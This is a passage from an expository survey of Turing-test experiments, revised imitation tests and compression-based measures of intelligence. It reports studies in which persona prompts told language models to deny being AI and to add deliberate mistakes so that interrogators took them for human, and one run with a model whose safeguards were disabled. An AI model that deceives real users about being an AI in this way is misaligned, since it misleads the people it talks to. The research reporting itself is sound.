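The researchers analysed 37 games of each kind. The 185 participants came from the university, and each played only once. Students and staff in computer science and philosophy couldn't take part in the machine game because Turing hadn't wanted experts as jurors. The interrogator sat in a separate room with a laptop for each witness, and practised beforehand with a dummy chatbot. The interrogator gave a verdict by putting sticky notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the laptops.

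The interrogators correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of the 37 games, so it fooled them 3% of the time. In the man-woman game they were right in only 16 of 37, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. By Copeland's rule, GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two games' results, but the abstract and the statistical analysis support the order given here.)

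If the pass mark is the man-woman baseline of 57%, GPT-4.5 would pass with its 73% win rate in Jones and Bergen's experiment, while LLaMA would narrowly fail with 56%. The comparison is rough because the interrogators were different people. The Canterbury result for the men was not significantly different from 50%, so the two pass marks may be close in practice.

The Canterbury researchers suggest that short time limits may explain the positive results of earlier experiments. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average in the machine game and 24 in the man-woman game. Only four machine games ended within five minutes, and the interrogator was right in all four. An interrogator with no time limit can also continue until sure, whereas a fixed limit cuts off the hardest cases.

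Time probably explains only a small part of the difference, however. Half the Canterbury machine games ended within 12 minutes, while Jones and Bergen's later experiment allowed 15 minutes and interrogators still identified GPT-5 only 41% of the time. The Canterbury researchers also found that game length had no effect on accuracy, though accuracy hardly varied, with only one wrong verdict in 37 machine games.

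GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the researchers chose it over GPT-4 partly because it cost less. This must have affected the result somewhat, but the model's age is unlikely to fully explain it, because 54% of interrogators in the earlier two-party tests judged GPT-4 to be human.

The prompt looks more important. Its instructions to GPT-4-Turbo were to play a Canterbury student, answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, deny being a robot, and make frequent grammatical errors. Few students chat formally, and formal language full of mistakes is even stranger. The prompt also included a request to wait before answering, as a person would, but a model that only produces text can't delay its replies without help from the surrounding software. Jones and Bergen found that changing only the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so a poor prompt could explain much of the failure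 in Canterbury.

The interrogators may have contributed too. Like the undergraduates in San Diego, they came from the same campus as the human witnesses, so a machine posing as a local student had to know the campus. They also played in person after a practice session and may have taken the game more seriously than people earning money online.

The Canterbury researchers think their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental, but that is hard to reconcile with the San Diego results. The Canterbury experiment does show that a language model with an unsuitable prompt can fail badly against careful interrogators. Running a recent model with a good persona prompt in the Canterbury set-up would help show how much the other differences between the two groups' tests matter.

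### Other games with human interrogators

A Finnish experiment moved the game to a smaller language and culture, which the researchers expected to make it harder for the model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model met the criterion that the researchers had set in advance. With only 33 definite verdicts, though, judges who could identify the machine 60% of the time would still do this badly in about one such experiment in five.

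*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put several people and language models into the same group chats. The people recognised 66% of the other humans, but only half of the participants they labelled human were human. The models were easy to spot by the length of their messages, which were more than three times as long as the humans' average of 5.3 words.

Turing kept voices hidden in his game, and hearing speech still seems to help judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time.

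GPT-5, the newest model in Jones and Bergen's experiments, came out in August 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since. Those models may not win more often. GPT-5 had a lower win rate on Prolific than GPT-4.5 had in shorter games, and the older LLaMA did almost as well as GPT-5 when both had 15 minutes and the same prompt. The hard part for a capable model is behaving like an ordinary person, and knowing more doesn't help much with that.

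### Judging without asking questions

People often have to judge a message or conversation without being able to question the writer. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, gave people transcripts of earlier Turing tests. These readers were less accurate than the original interrogators and did worse than chance overall. They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did the actual humans. These results fit Shieber's point that a transcript gives a reader weaker evidence than the interrogator had.

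Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, applied the same approach on a much larger scale in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. A judge usually saw a single answer or a fixed conversation and had to say whether it came from a human or a machine. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives these results:

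| Task | Human answers called human | AI answers called AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Associating a word with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming the main colour in an image | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Listing objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The averages are close to the 50% that guessing would give. For eye movements, this is weak evidence about the machines, because people are bad at judging eye movements. When the researchers laid eye movements over the wrong picture, the judges did no better than chance at telling human from machine.

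The conversation results depended heavily on whether the judge could ask questions. In a live three-party version, judges questioned a person and the model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they identified the machine every time, even when the human witnesses tried to talk like machines. Sometimes the model's replies revealed that it was an AI by giving that as the reason for refusing a question. Other clues were its weak answers to personal questions, its excessive scientific knowledge, and the length and timing of its replies.

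Zhang and colleagues then ran 188 more trials using a LLaMA-3 model with its safeguards disabled, and the judges no longer identified the machine every time. So they had recognised the earlier model partly by the way its developers had trained it to behave, which has little to do with its ability. The judges also became more accurate as the conversations grew longer. In the main tests, AI experts were better than other people at recognising machine answers, whereas Jones and Bergen had found no reliable benefit from knowing about language models.

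On image captioning, at least, machines rank differently when judged by imitation than when judged by performance. A model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP on standard measures of caption accuracy, but BLIP was better at passing for human. GPT-4o was a more capable general model than either, yet its captions were no harder to identify as machine-written than those of some older programs built only for captioning.

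### AI as the interrogator

Language models make poor interrogators so far. *When machines judge humanness* describes an experiment in which seven of them, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questioned hidden witnesses. Müller (2026) reported in October, in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, that the judge could ask up to ten questions and then had to give a verdict, a probability and its reasons. The human witnesses were 20 members of the research group.

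*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that judges identified only three AI witnesses in 98 tests. All three had received only a minimal prompt. When a longer prompt told the witnesses to keep up a consistent personality, vary their short replies and make small mistakes, the judges identified none of them. On average, the judges gave AI witnesses an 88% probability of being human, compared with 78% for real humans.

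Like the people in San Diego, the AI judges relied mostly on social cues. They most often cited how authentic a witness's personality seemed and how believable its emotions were, both of which a persona prompt can supply well. When they correctly identified a machine, it was mainly because its answers were too orderly and uniform.

Other experiments had similar results. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, the AI examiners were right 47% of the time and tended to call everyone human. In *Human or Machine?*, nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy on spoken dialogues. The best model reached 63%, compared with 73% for people.

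Simple programs can do much better when trained for the job. Zhang and colleagues trained a basic statistical classifier on thousands of captions labelled as human or machine. It then recognised 72% of human captions and 83% of machine ones, compared with 67% and 46% for human judges. In the conversation task it beat people at spotting machines, though it processed only one sentence at a time. But it did slightly worse than human judges on conversation from a model it hadn't trained on. So human and machine text differ in detectable ways that people overlook, but these differences vary from one model to another.

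A classifier like this also shows how much "indistinguishable" depends on the judge. The same captions can pass with a human interrogator but fail with a program that has no general intelligence.

### More human than humans

GPT-4.5 behaved differently enough from people to win 73% of its games. Jones and Bergen argue that this shouldn't count as a failure to imitate them, because people differ from one another too. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might be chosen more often because of their personality or the way they write. A machine can likewise come across as more human than most of its opponents.

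That defence is reasonable if passing means being accepted as human. It requires giving up the idea behind the 50% standard, that an interrogator would have no basis for telling the two witnesses apart. A score well above 50% shows that interrogators consistently favour the wrong witness.

Jones and Bergen explain the mistake by noting that interrogators can't observe human-likeness directly. They can only compare each witness with what they expect of people and of an AI. In 1950, ability at maths or chess might have seemed a good sign of a human. Now people expect machines to be good at both, so they look for slang, mistakes and personality instead, and developers can tell a model to provide them. Those expectations may change again as people get used to machines that write this way, and the same model with the same prompt could start to lose. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures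 how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how little it resembles their idea of an AI.

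## Revised versions of the Turing test

Language models can now beat ordinary people in short, typed versions of the imitation game. Researchers proposed changes to the game long before this was possible, usually because they thought a machine could win without some ability that intelligence requires. Most of the revisions add to the conversation or replace it with another task. Two revisions from 2026 change whom the machine has to imitate.

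### Bodies as well as words

Turing hid the machine and the human from the interrogator so that the machine wouldn't be judged by its looks. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought the test left out too much of what people can do, such as recognising and handling objects. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed a Total Turing Test for robots. The robot doesn't have to look human, but it must do everything people can do in the real world, in a way that people can't distinguish from how a human does it.

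Harnad's main reason was that many different mechanisms could produce a fragment of human behaviour, such as playing chess, but far fewer could produce all of it. The more behaviour a test covers, the less likely a machine with the wrong mechanism is to pass. He also doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test without bodily abilities. Someone learning a language from only a dictionary would go from one unknown word to another without learning what any of them meant, and he thought a machine with access only to words would be in the same position.

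Language models that learned mostly from text have since won typed imitation games, which counts against this doubt. But Harnad wouldn't accept those wins as passes. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), he wrote that a machine must be able to keep up the performance for a lifetime, and that fooling judges in a single session is scientifically meaningless.

He also claimed that the Total Turing Test is immune to Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle can take the computer's place because a program is the same program whoever runs it. But a robot also needs cameras and limbs, and Searle can't turn light into signals by following a rule book. If he handles only the signals that come out of the camera, he isn't the whole system, so his failure to understand them isn't evidence that the robot doesn't understand.

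Harnad's argument looks a lot like the systems reply, which he dismissed as hand-waving. Its one advantage is that a man can't memorise a camera the way he can memorise a rule book. Still, it only blocks Searle's argument and gives no reason to think the robot understands anything. Harnad accepted that no Turing test can guarantee that a machine has a mind.

An even stricter test could require the robot's insides to work like ours, or to be made of the same material. Harnad thought this unnecessary. He imagined nine friends of forty years who all turn out to be man-made, some with synthetic insides and some with biological ones, and asked which of them could safely lose their civil rights. He expected everyone to answer "none". Most people probably would, but perhaps only out of caution. We might refuse to take away a friend's rights even if we thought there was at most a 50% chance that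 the friend had a mind.

French thought the typed test was already too hard to be useful, so he objected that making it harder was pointless. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he compared this to replacing a rock that nobody can lift with a 25-tonne one in a test of strength. He meant a typed test with rigorous questioning, which may still be very hard. But the best programs can now pass ordinary typed games, so a test of bodily skill can provide information that those games can't.

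*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "embodied Turing test" that starts with animals. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The machine can be a robot or a simulated body, and researchers would compare its movements with recordings of the real species. They would begin with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. Zador and colleagues argue that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought only recently, so most of the work of building general AI is in matching what animals can do.

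This answers Hayes and Ford's complaint that a machine with the abilities of a dog would score nothing on Turing's test. However, Zador and colleagues define passing both as skill comparable to the animal's, which is a performance criterion, and as behaviour indistinguishable from the animal's, which is an imitation criterion. A machine that built much better dams than any beaver would meet the first criterion but not the second. No machine was close to meeting either when they wrote in 2023.

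### A specialist as the opponent

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that reproduce expert judgment, thought Turing's test mainly measured breadth of knowledge. A computer would need a huge stock of everyday knowledge to pass, and could fail even if it were as good as Einstein at physics. *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) proposed testing depth of reasoning instead.

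His test uses three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each, a member of the US National Academies plays against the computer, and another member from the same field questions both without knowing which is which. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations or theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers can restrict everyone to the field's jargon, so that the computer doesn't need a full command of ordinary English. The computer passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields can't reliably pick out the human.

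That last rule is generous, because if each judge gave a single verdict and was right 80% of the time, at least one of the three would be wrong in almost half of all contests. Feigenbaum suggested playing several times with different pairs of experts, which would help, but he didn't say how many games or what counts as "reliably".

A pass would be good evidence of expertise in one field, since the judge is well qualified to notice a bad answer. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a judge might recognise a computer by its prose style even if its astrophysics was good. Feigenbaum also pointed out that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to identify, because it would offer correct or interesting theories that no human had yet reached. His test therefore has the same fault as Turing's at a higher level, since a machine that is better than the experts would have to hide this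 in order to pass.

### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that didn't reward deception and was easy to mark. In 2011 he proposed using sentences in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. He called them Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened to the idea.

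In the best-known Winograd schema, the test-taker must say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" changes it to the suitcase. People see this at once, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the change reverses the answer. The examiner picks one sentence of the pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase in both sentences and be right about only one, so its expected score is 50%. Any other trick that ignores the change in wording has the same expected score.

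A program could exploit the word that differs between the two versions of a Winograd schema, so Levesque ruled out pairs that word associations could settle. In one excluded example, the women stopped taking the pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Pills can't be pregnant, so a program could answer without understanding the sentence. In another, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so "fast" or so "slow". A program could use the fact that "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

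Humans score about 95%. Writing the schemas was slow, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. Partly for this reason, the only contest, in 2016, used 60 simpler, unpaired pronoun problems taken from books and other texts. The best of six programs scored 58%.

Programs soon scored well on the test. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first better-than-chance score on the original collection of schemas was 57.1%, in 2018. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5%, and that November another reached 90.1%. Developers had given these models extra training on similar pronoun problems. Levesque's group had meant the schemas for programs that could already resolve pronouns in general, and saw no point in training a program specifically to solve them.

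Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, conclude that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense. There are two reasons to believe them, although their conclusion could be an example of the AI effect. In February 2011, long before any program did well, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence. And when other researchers tightened the scoring and removed various flaws, the models' scores dropped significantly.

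One of those flaws was that simple word associations still gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences that researchers usually use. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed, depending on the version. People often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. The paired design can't catch a program that uses this association, because "repaired" suggests the roof and "removed" suggests the tree, and both answers are right. These sentences are only 14% of the total, though, so they can't by themselves explain a score of 90%.

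Researchers can now learn very little about a new model from a high score on Winograd schemas, because the schemas have been public for years and the best systems were already close to the human score in 2019.

### The Lovelace tests

Ada Lovelace's objection was that a machine can't originate anything. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned it into a test. A machine passes if it meets these conditions:

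1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. It produced this output by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault.
3. Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how it did so.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine could pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the machine could explain its output, given enough time. Even if the machine had learned from data, the designer could work out which data led to the result. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that programs that learn to generate text or images come closer to passing because no expert wrote the outputs into them.

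Because "explain" is vague, people disagree about whether a language model passes the test. Its developers can record every calculation that produced a poem, but usually can't say why the model chose one image over another. The model fails if the record counts as an explanation and passes if it doesn't.

A worse problem is that the result depends on how well the makers understand their machine. Suppose two companies build identical models and only one has good tools for tracing how its model works. The same poem would then count as original only at the company without those tools. A machine could also lose its originality without changing, because someone published a better method of analysis.

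Riedl's version drops the requirement that nobody can explain the output. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and sets conditions. One of Riedl's examples is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes that round if the evaluator agrees that the result is a story and meets the conditions. The machine only has to do as well as an unskilled person, and a referee rejects requests that would be unrealistic for an average human.

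In Riedl's test, each evaluator starts with one condition and adds another every round until the machine fails. The machine's score is the mean number of rounds it passes, so passing 3, 5 and 7 rounds with three evaluators gives a score of 5. Riedl set no pass mark, so the score can be used to compare machines but not to establish that any of them is intelligent.

This is a performance test, since the machine doesn't have to pretend to be anyone. Riedl said in 2014 that no story generator could pass. Today a chatbot can easily write the talking-cat story, though someone would have to run the test to find out how many conditions it can handle. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes the test for requiring a lot of human labour. The test also measures originality less well than its name suggests, because a dull story that meets every condition gets full marks.

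In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) went back to comparing machines with humans. She showed 46 master's students in cognitive science or computer science paintings by people and images by the program DALL-E 2. In some conditions the students did no better than chance at telling them apart, and they liked the AI images about as much. But the AI images came from those that OpenAI, the program's developer, chose to post online, so they were probably better than its usual output. One reworked Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*, so it would hardly have been evidence of originality even if everyone had taken it for a human painting.

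### Any agent imitating any other

In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) drop humans as the standard. Their Generalized Turing Test works for any two agents that can exchange messages.

B acts as judge and questions a hidden partner. Half the time the partner is another B, and half the time it is an A told to imitate B. A passes against B if the judge identifies the partner correctly at most ½ + ε of the time, where ε is a chosen margin over guessing. If ε is 0.05, A passes if the judge is right in at most 55% of games. The two-party form of Turing's test is the case where A is a machine and B is a human.

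If A passes against B, and B passes against C, it seems A should pass against C, because A can do whatever B does, including imitate C. If this always held, the test would put agents in order.

Passing is not always transitive. Suppose C judges its partners by playing chess with them. B can play chess but judges its partners only by making small talk, and A is good at small talk but can't play chess. A then passes when B is the judge, and B passes when C is the judge, but C catches A at once because B never tested A's chess.

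Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the order holds under extra assumptions. The main one is that B, when judging, sometimes asks its partner to imitate C and then questions it as C would. In the example, B would sometimes demand a game of chess. If B does this with probability ζ, then A passes against C with a margin of

α/ζ + β + γ + δ

Here α is A's margin against B, and β is B's margin against C. The term γ measures how far B's imitation of C as a judge differs from the real C. The last term, δ, allows for the chance that A does worse when told to imitate C directly than when told to imitate B imitating C. Even if the last three terms are zero, an α of 0.02 and a ζ of 0.1 give a margin of 0.2, so C might be right 70% of the time. So the theorem is useful only if B plays C's part fairly often. Current language models aren't trained to do this, and Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim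 that they meet the assumptions.

An agent can also fail for a reason unrelated to ability. If every copy of B stores the same password and B asks its partner for it, A can't answer, however capable it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore define a variant in which A can question a copy of B before the game, so A can ask for the password and then pass perfectly. French's questions about Flugblogs work a little like a password, since people who grew up as humans share answers that an intelligent outsider might not.

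Nine language models current in spring 2026 played 2,160 games in a trial of the test. A model's fooling score is how often it was accepted as the model it was imitating. Its judging score is how often it was right as judge, and its Turing score is the average of the two. The last column gives each model's rank on a benchmark index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Turing score | Fooling score | Judging score | Benchmark rank |
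|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 72.1% | 77.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 90.7% | 55.0% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.6% | 74.5% | 56.8% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57.1% | 56.5% | 57.8% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 47.1% | 49.5% | 44.8% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.4% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 44.5% | 38.0% | 51.0% | 9 |

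The two rankings differ only in the order of two pairs of neighbouring models. Their rank correlation is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is impressive for a test with no set questions or answer key, but the models ranged from small ones to some of the best available, and almost any demanding test would put them in roughly this order. Imitation also explains only part of the match. If we rank the models by fooling score alone, the correlation falls to 0.73, and DeepSeek-V3.2 comes second.

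### Whether imitating a weaker agent shows ability

There is a good argument that a stronger agent should find it easier to imitate a weaker one than the reverse. For example, someone who adds perfectly can drop a carry on purpose, but someone who doesn't know how to carry can't produce the right sum.

This works only if the judge asks about abilities, but the models mostly asked about their partner's identity or style. Such questions appeared in 88.5% of the games whose questions Mitropolsky and colleagues could classify, while only 7.2% had questions of substance and none about identity or style. When judges were told to ignore style and set a real task, Claude Opus 4.6 became much worse at catching impostors. It caught Gemini in 1 of 25 games, down from 22 of 40, and the much weaker Qwen3 in 7 of 25, down from 24 of 25. Opus had apparently been recognising its own style more than its own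 level of ability.

An agent can also pass because the judge is bad. GPT-5.4 labelled nearly every partner an impostor, so it correctly identified Opus in 39 of 40 games but its own copies in only 7 of 39. Its overall accuracy was about 58%. If ε is 0.1, Opus therefore passes, even though GPT-5.4 almost always detected it.

Passing against a weaker agent shows, at best, that an agent can do the things the weaker one thought to ask about and could check. A judge that tested only addition would pass anything that could add. Failing against a weaker agent shows even less, because the impostor may not know the weaker agent's habits. Letting models question their targets beforehand helped Gemini imitate Opus but worsened its imitation of the weaker Mistral Large, perhaps because Gemini exaggerated what it had noticed. Mitropolsky and colleagues acknowledge that the match with benchmarks doesn't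 establish that the test measures general intelligence.

### Imitating one person

Interrogators in the ordinary test compare each witness with their own idea of a human, so a machine with a slangy persona can be judged human more often than real people. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) replaces that vague standard with a particular person. In its Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator chats with someone they know and with an impersonator, and has up to ten minutes to say which is the real one. Everyone discusses a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and players can't identify the real person by asking about shared memories, such as last year's birthday present.

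Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew one another. Interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is not significantly better than guessing. This result provides a human baseline, much as the man-woman game does in Copeland's reading of Turing.

They then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model, and drew on 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations. The prompt also contained his results on a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part without being told that one of the players was an AI.

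| Players | Interrogators' choice |
|---|---|
| The AI and a friend, both imitating the author | The AI in 7 of 10 rounds |
| The author and the AI | The author in 13 of 20 rounds |

The AI was more convincing as the author than his friends were, but less convincing than the author himself. Neither result differs significantly from chance. Even if interrogators could pick out the author 65% of the time, an experiment with 20 rounds would detect this only about one time in four. All the AI results concern a single person, who had an unusually large archive and helped design the system.

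The friends who spotted something wrong often said the imitation was overdone. One complained about too many emojis, and another noticed that "Yo bruh" came up three times in the same format. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

Close friends are probably much harder to fool than strangers. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a similar project, the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods failed to fool people who knew the target but did far better with strangers. Fooling friends would be strong evidence that a system can reproduce someone's manner and draw on their history, but weak evidence of intelligence, because the author's friends are intelligent too and most of them were worse than the AI at imitating him.

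## Intelligence as compression

The result of an imitation game depends on the judge. Some computer scientists have proposed instead measuring intelligence by how few bits a program needs to encode data, usually human writing, without losing any information. They argue that a program can shorten data only by finding patterns in it, and that finding patterns is a large part of intelligence.

### Prediction as coding

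Any good predictor can serve as a compressor. If it gives the next symbol a probability *p*, the compressor can store that symbol in about −log₂ *p* bits. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. As He (2026) notes in *tufazip*, doubling the probability of the symbol that occurs saves one bit.

A string of 1,000 zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits to store uncompressed. Encoding it with a predictor that gives each correct symbol a probability of 0.5 doesn't shorten it, but a predictor that gives each correct symbol 0.9 reduces it to about 152 bits, because each symbol then takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits.

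Arithmetic coding gets very close to these figures. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It divides this interval in proportion to the probabilities of the possible next symbols, keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurs, and repeats the process inside that part. After 1,000 symbols, each given a probability of 0.9, the remaining interval is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ wide, and picking out a number inside it takes about 152 binary digits. The decoder runs the same predictor, divides the interval the same way, and recovers each symbol by checking which part the number falls in.

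The figure of 152 bits is correct only if the predictor's top choice is always the right symbol. If it assigns its top choice a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, each of the 100 misses takes 3.3 bits and the total is about 469 bits. If it assigns 0.99 and is still right 90% of the time, the total rises to about 677 bits. Overconfidence therefore makes compression worse, as ignorance does.

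A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If one continuation of a text adds five bits to the compressed file and another adds eight, we can treat the first as eight times as probable.

Developers first train language models on this task by adjusting the models' parameters to reduce the average of −log₂ *p* over an enormous collection of text. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that this is the same as reducing the number of bits needed to encode the text.

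### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, although they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. Compressors are useful only because most of the data we want to store is far from random.

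No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one existed, we could write a second program that uses it to check every string in order and print the first with a complexity above 10¹⁰⁰ bits. This second program would be fairly short, since the number 10¹⁰⁰ takes little space to write down. But by definition, no program of 10¹⁰⁰ bits or fewer can print that string, so the first program can't exist. Running every short program to see what it prints doesn't work either, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell which. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but we can seldom know that no shorter description exists.

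Complexity also depends on the reference machine, the universal computer on which we measure program lengths. We can run a program written for one machine on another by adding an interpreter, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. A difference of 10,000 bits is negligible for a file with a complexity of a billion bits, but for a 50-bit string, the choice of machine can affect the complexity more than the string's contents do.

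The interpreter can also be arbitrarily long. On a machine with the text of Wikipedia built in, that text would have a complexity of only a few bits. Ruling out such a machine as rigged seems reasonable, but we can't determine from the mathematics which machines are fair.

### Solomonoff induction

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff used program length to decide what to predict. His method considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The probability that a given symbol comes next is the share of the total weight held by programs that print that symbol next. A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much.

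Suppose the data so far are "01" repeated 50 times. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints it 50 times and then prints only ones. The second program fits the data just as well, but it has to store the number 50 and an instruction for what to do afterwards, so it gets much less weight. This weighting is a precise version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

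If a computable process generates the data, the total expected squared error of Solomonoff's predictions stays below a finite bound, however long the data continue. The bound is proportional to the complexity of the process, so the method learns simple patterns quickly. Its early predictions, however, depend on the reference machine. Practical compressors can only approximate the method, because running it exactly would require knowing what every program does.

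### A compression task for the Turing test

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed adding a compression requirement to the Turing test, partly in response to Block and Searle. The machine would have to hold a conversation and show that it had a compressed representation of what it was talking about. The survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) discusses the idea as a way to exclude lookup tables.

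A compression test excludes lookup tables such as Block's if the examiner looks inside the machine and measures how much storage it uses. If the examiner instead gives the machine a new text and asks for a shorter encoding, the test depends only on behaviour, and a table even larger than Block's could in principle pass by storing the right encoding for every text that might come up.

The compression requirement is a much weaker answer to Searle. The man in his Chinese room could carry out a compression program by hand and still know no Chinese. Dowe and Hájek could say that finding the patterns in a language is part of understanding it. But Searle would reply that the man has found only patterns of shapes, so they would still need an argument against his original claim.

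### Mahoney's text test

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression. The central problem in compressing text is telling probable strings from improbable ones. *Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives the example of "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach", which sound alike. A program needs some knowledge of English to assign the first a much higher probability.

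Legg and Hutter connect compression to Turing's game. To compress a very large collection of dialogue extremely well, a program would have to assign accurate probabilities to the replies people might make at each point. It could then choose its own replies according to those probabilities, and so avoid saying something improbable for a human, which is how a machine fails the Turing test.

That argument seems right for a perfect predictor, but a machine needs less ability than that to pass the Turing test. A witness asked about a favourite film only has to name a plausible one, whereas a compressor has to give a sensible probability to whichever film the other person actually named. The language models that won typed imitation games with a persona prompt only had to be convincing as one sort of person.

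When the data are human writing, Mahoney's compression test partly measures how well a program has learned human errors, which makes it closer to the imitation criterion than it looks. If one person in 20 drops the carry when adding 34957 and 70764 and writes 105621, the best predictor of what people write gives that wrong answer a probability of about 5%. A program that was certain of the correct answer would need many extra bits to encode the mistake whenever a writer made it. The test does avoid two of Hayes and Ford's complaints about the imitation game, because it measures partial progress and doesn't require the program to deceive anyone.

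Comparing compressors with people is also less useful than it once seemed. According to Legg and Hutter, the best compressors in 2007 needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people's ability to predict text corresponded to about one. The program that best compresses a large Wikipedia file now needs 0.8 bits per character. This doesn't show that it predicts ordinary prose better than people do, because the file contains a lot of repetitive formatting. The program also can't hold a conversation, so a score below one bit per character isn't enough to show intelligence.

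A compression score averaged over a whole text can hide important failures. Suppose a detective novel has a million characters and takes a million bits to encode. A program that has worked out which of eight equally likely suspects is the murderer saves three bits when the detective announces the name. It could save thousands by learning how the author uses commas. Reasoning helps with compression, but much of the score comes from other things.

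### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, used complexity to make something closer to an IQ test. In his C-test, people or machines continue a series, and the difficulty of each question depends on the complexity of the pattern. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m", because each letter is three places after the last. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" is harder. It continues with "g", because the letters alternate between two series, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other moving forwards two letters at a time.

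Many series have more than one reasonable continuation. "1, 2, 4" could continue with 8 if each number is double the last, or with 7 if the differences grow by one. The C-test uses only questions in which one explanation is much simpler than all the others.

Since Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, Hernández-Orallo used a version devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 50-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 60, and a 45-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 65. The complexity of a series is the lowest score of any program that produces it. An examiner who has found a program with a score of 60 can check every program that might score lower, because there are finitely many and each can run for only a limited time.

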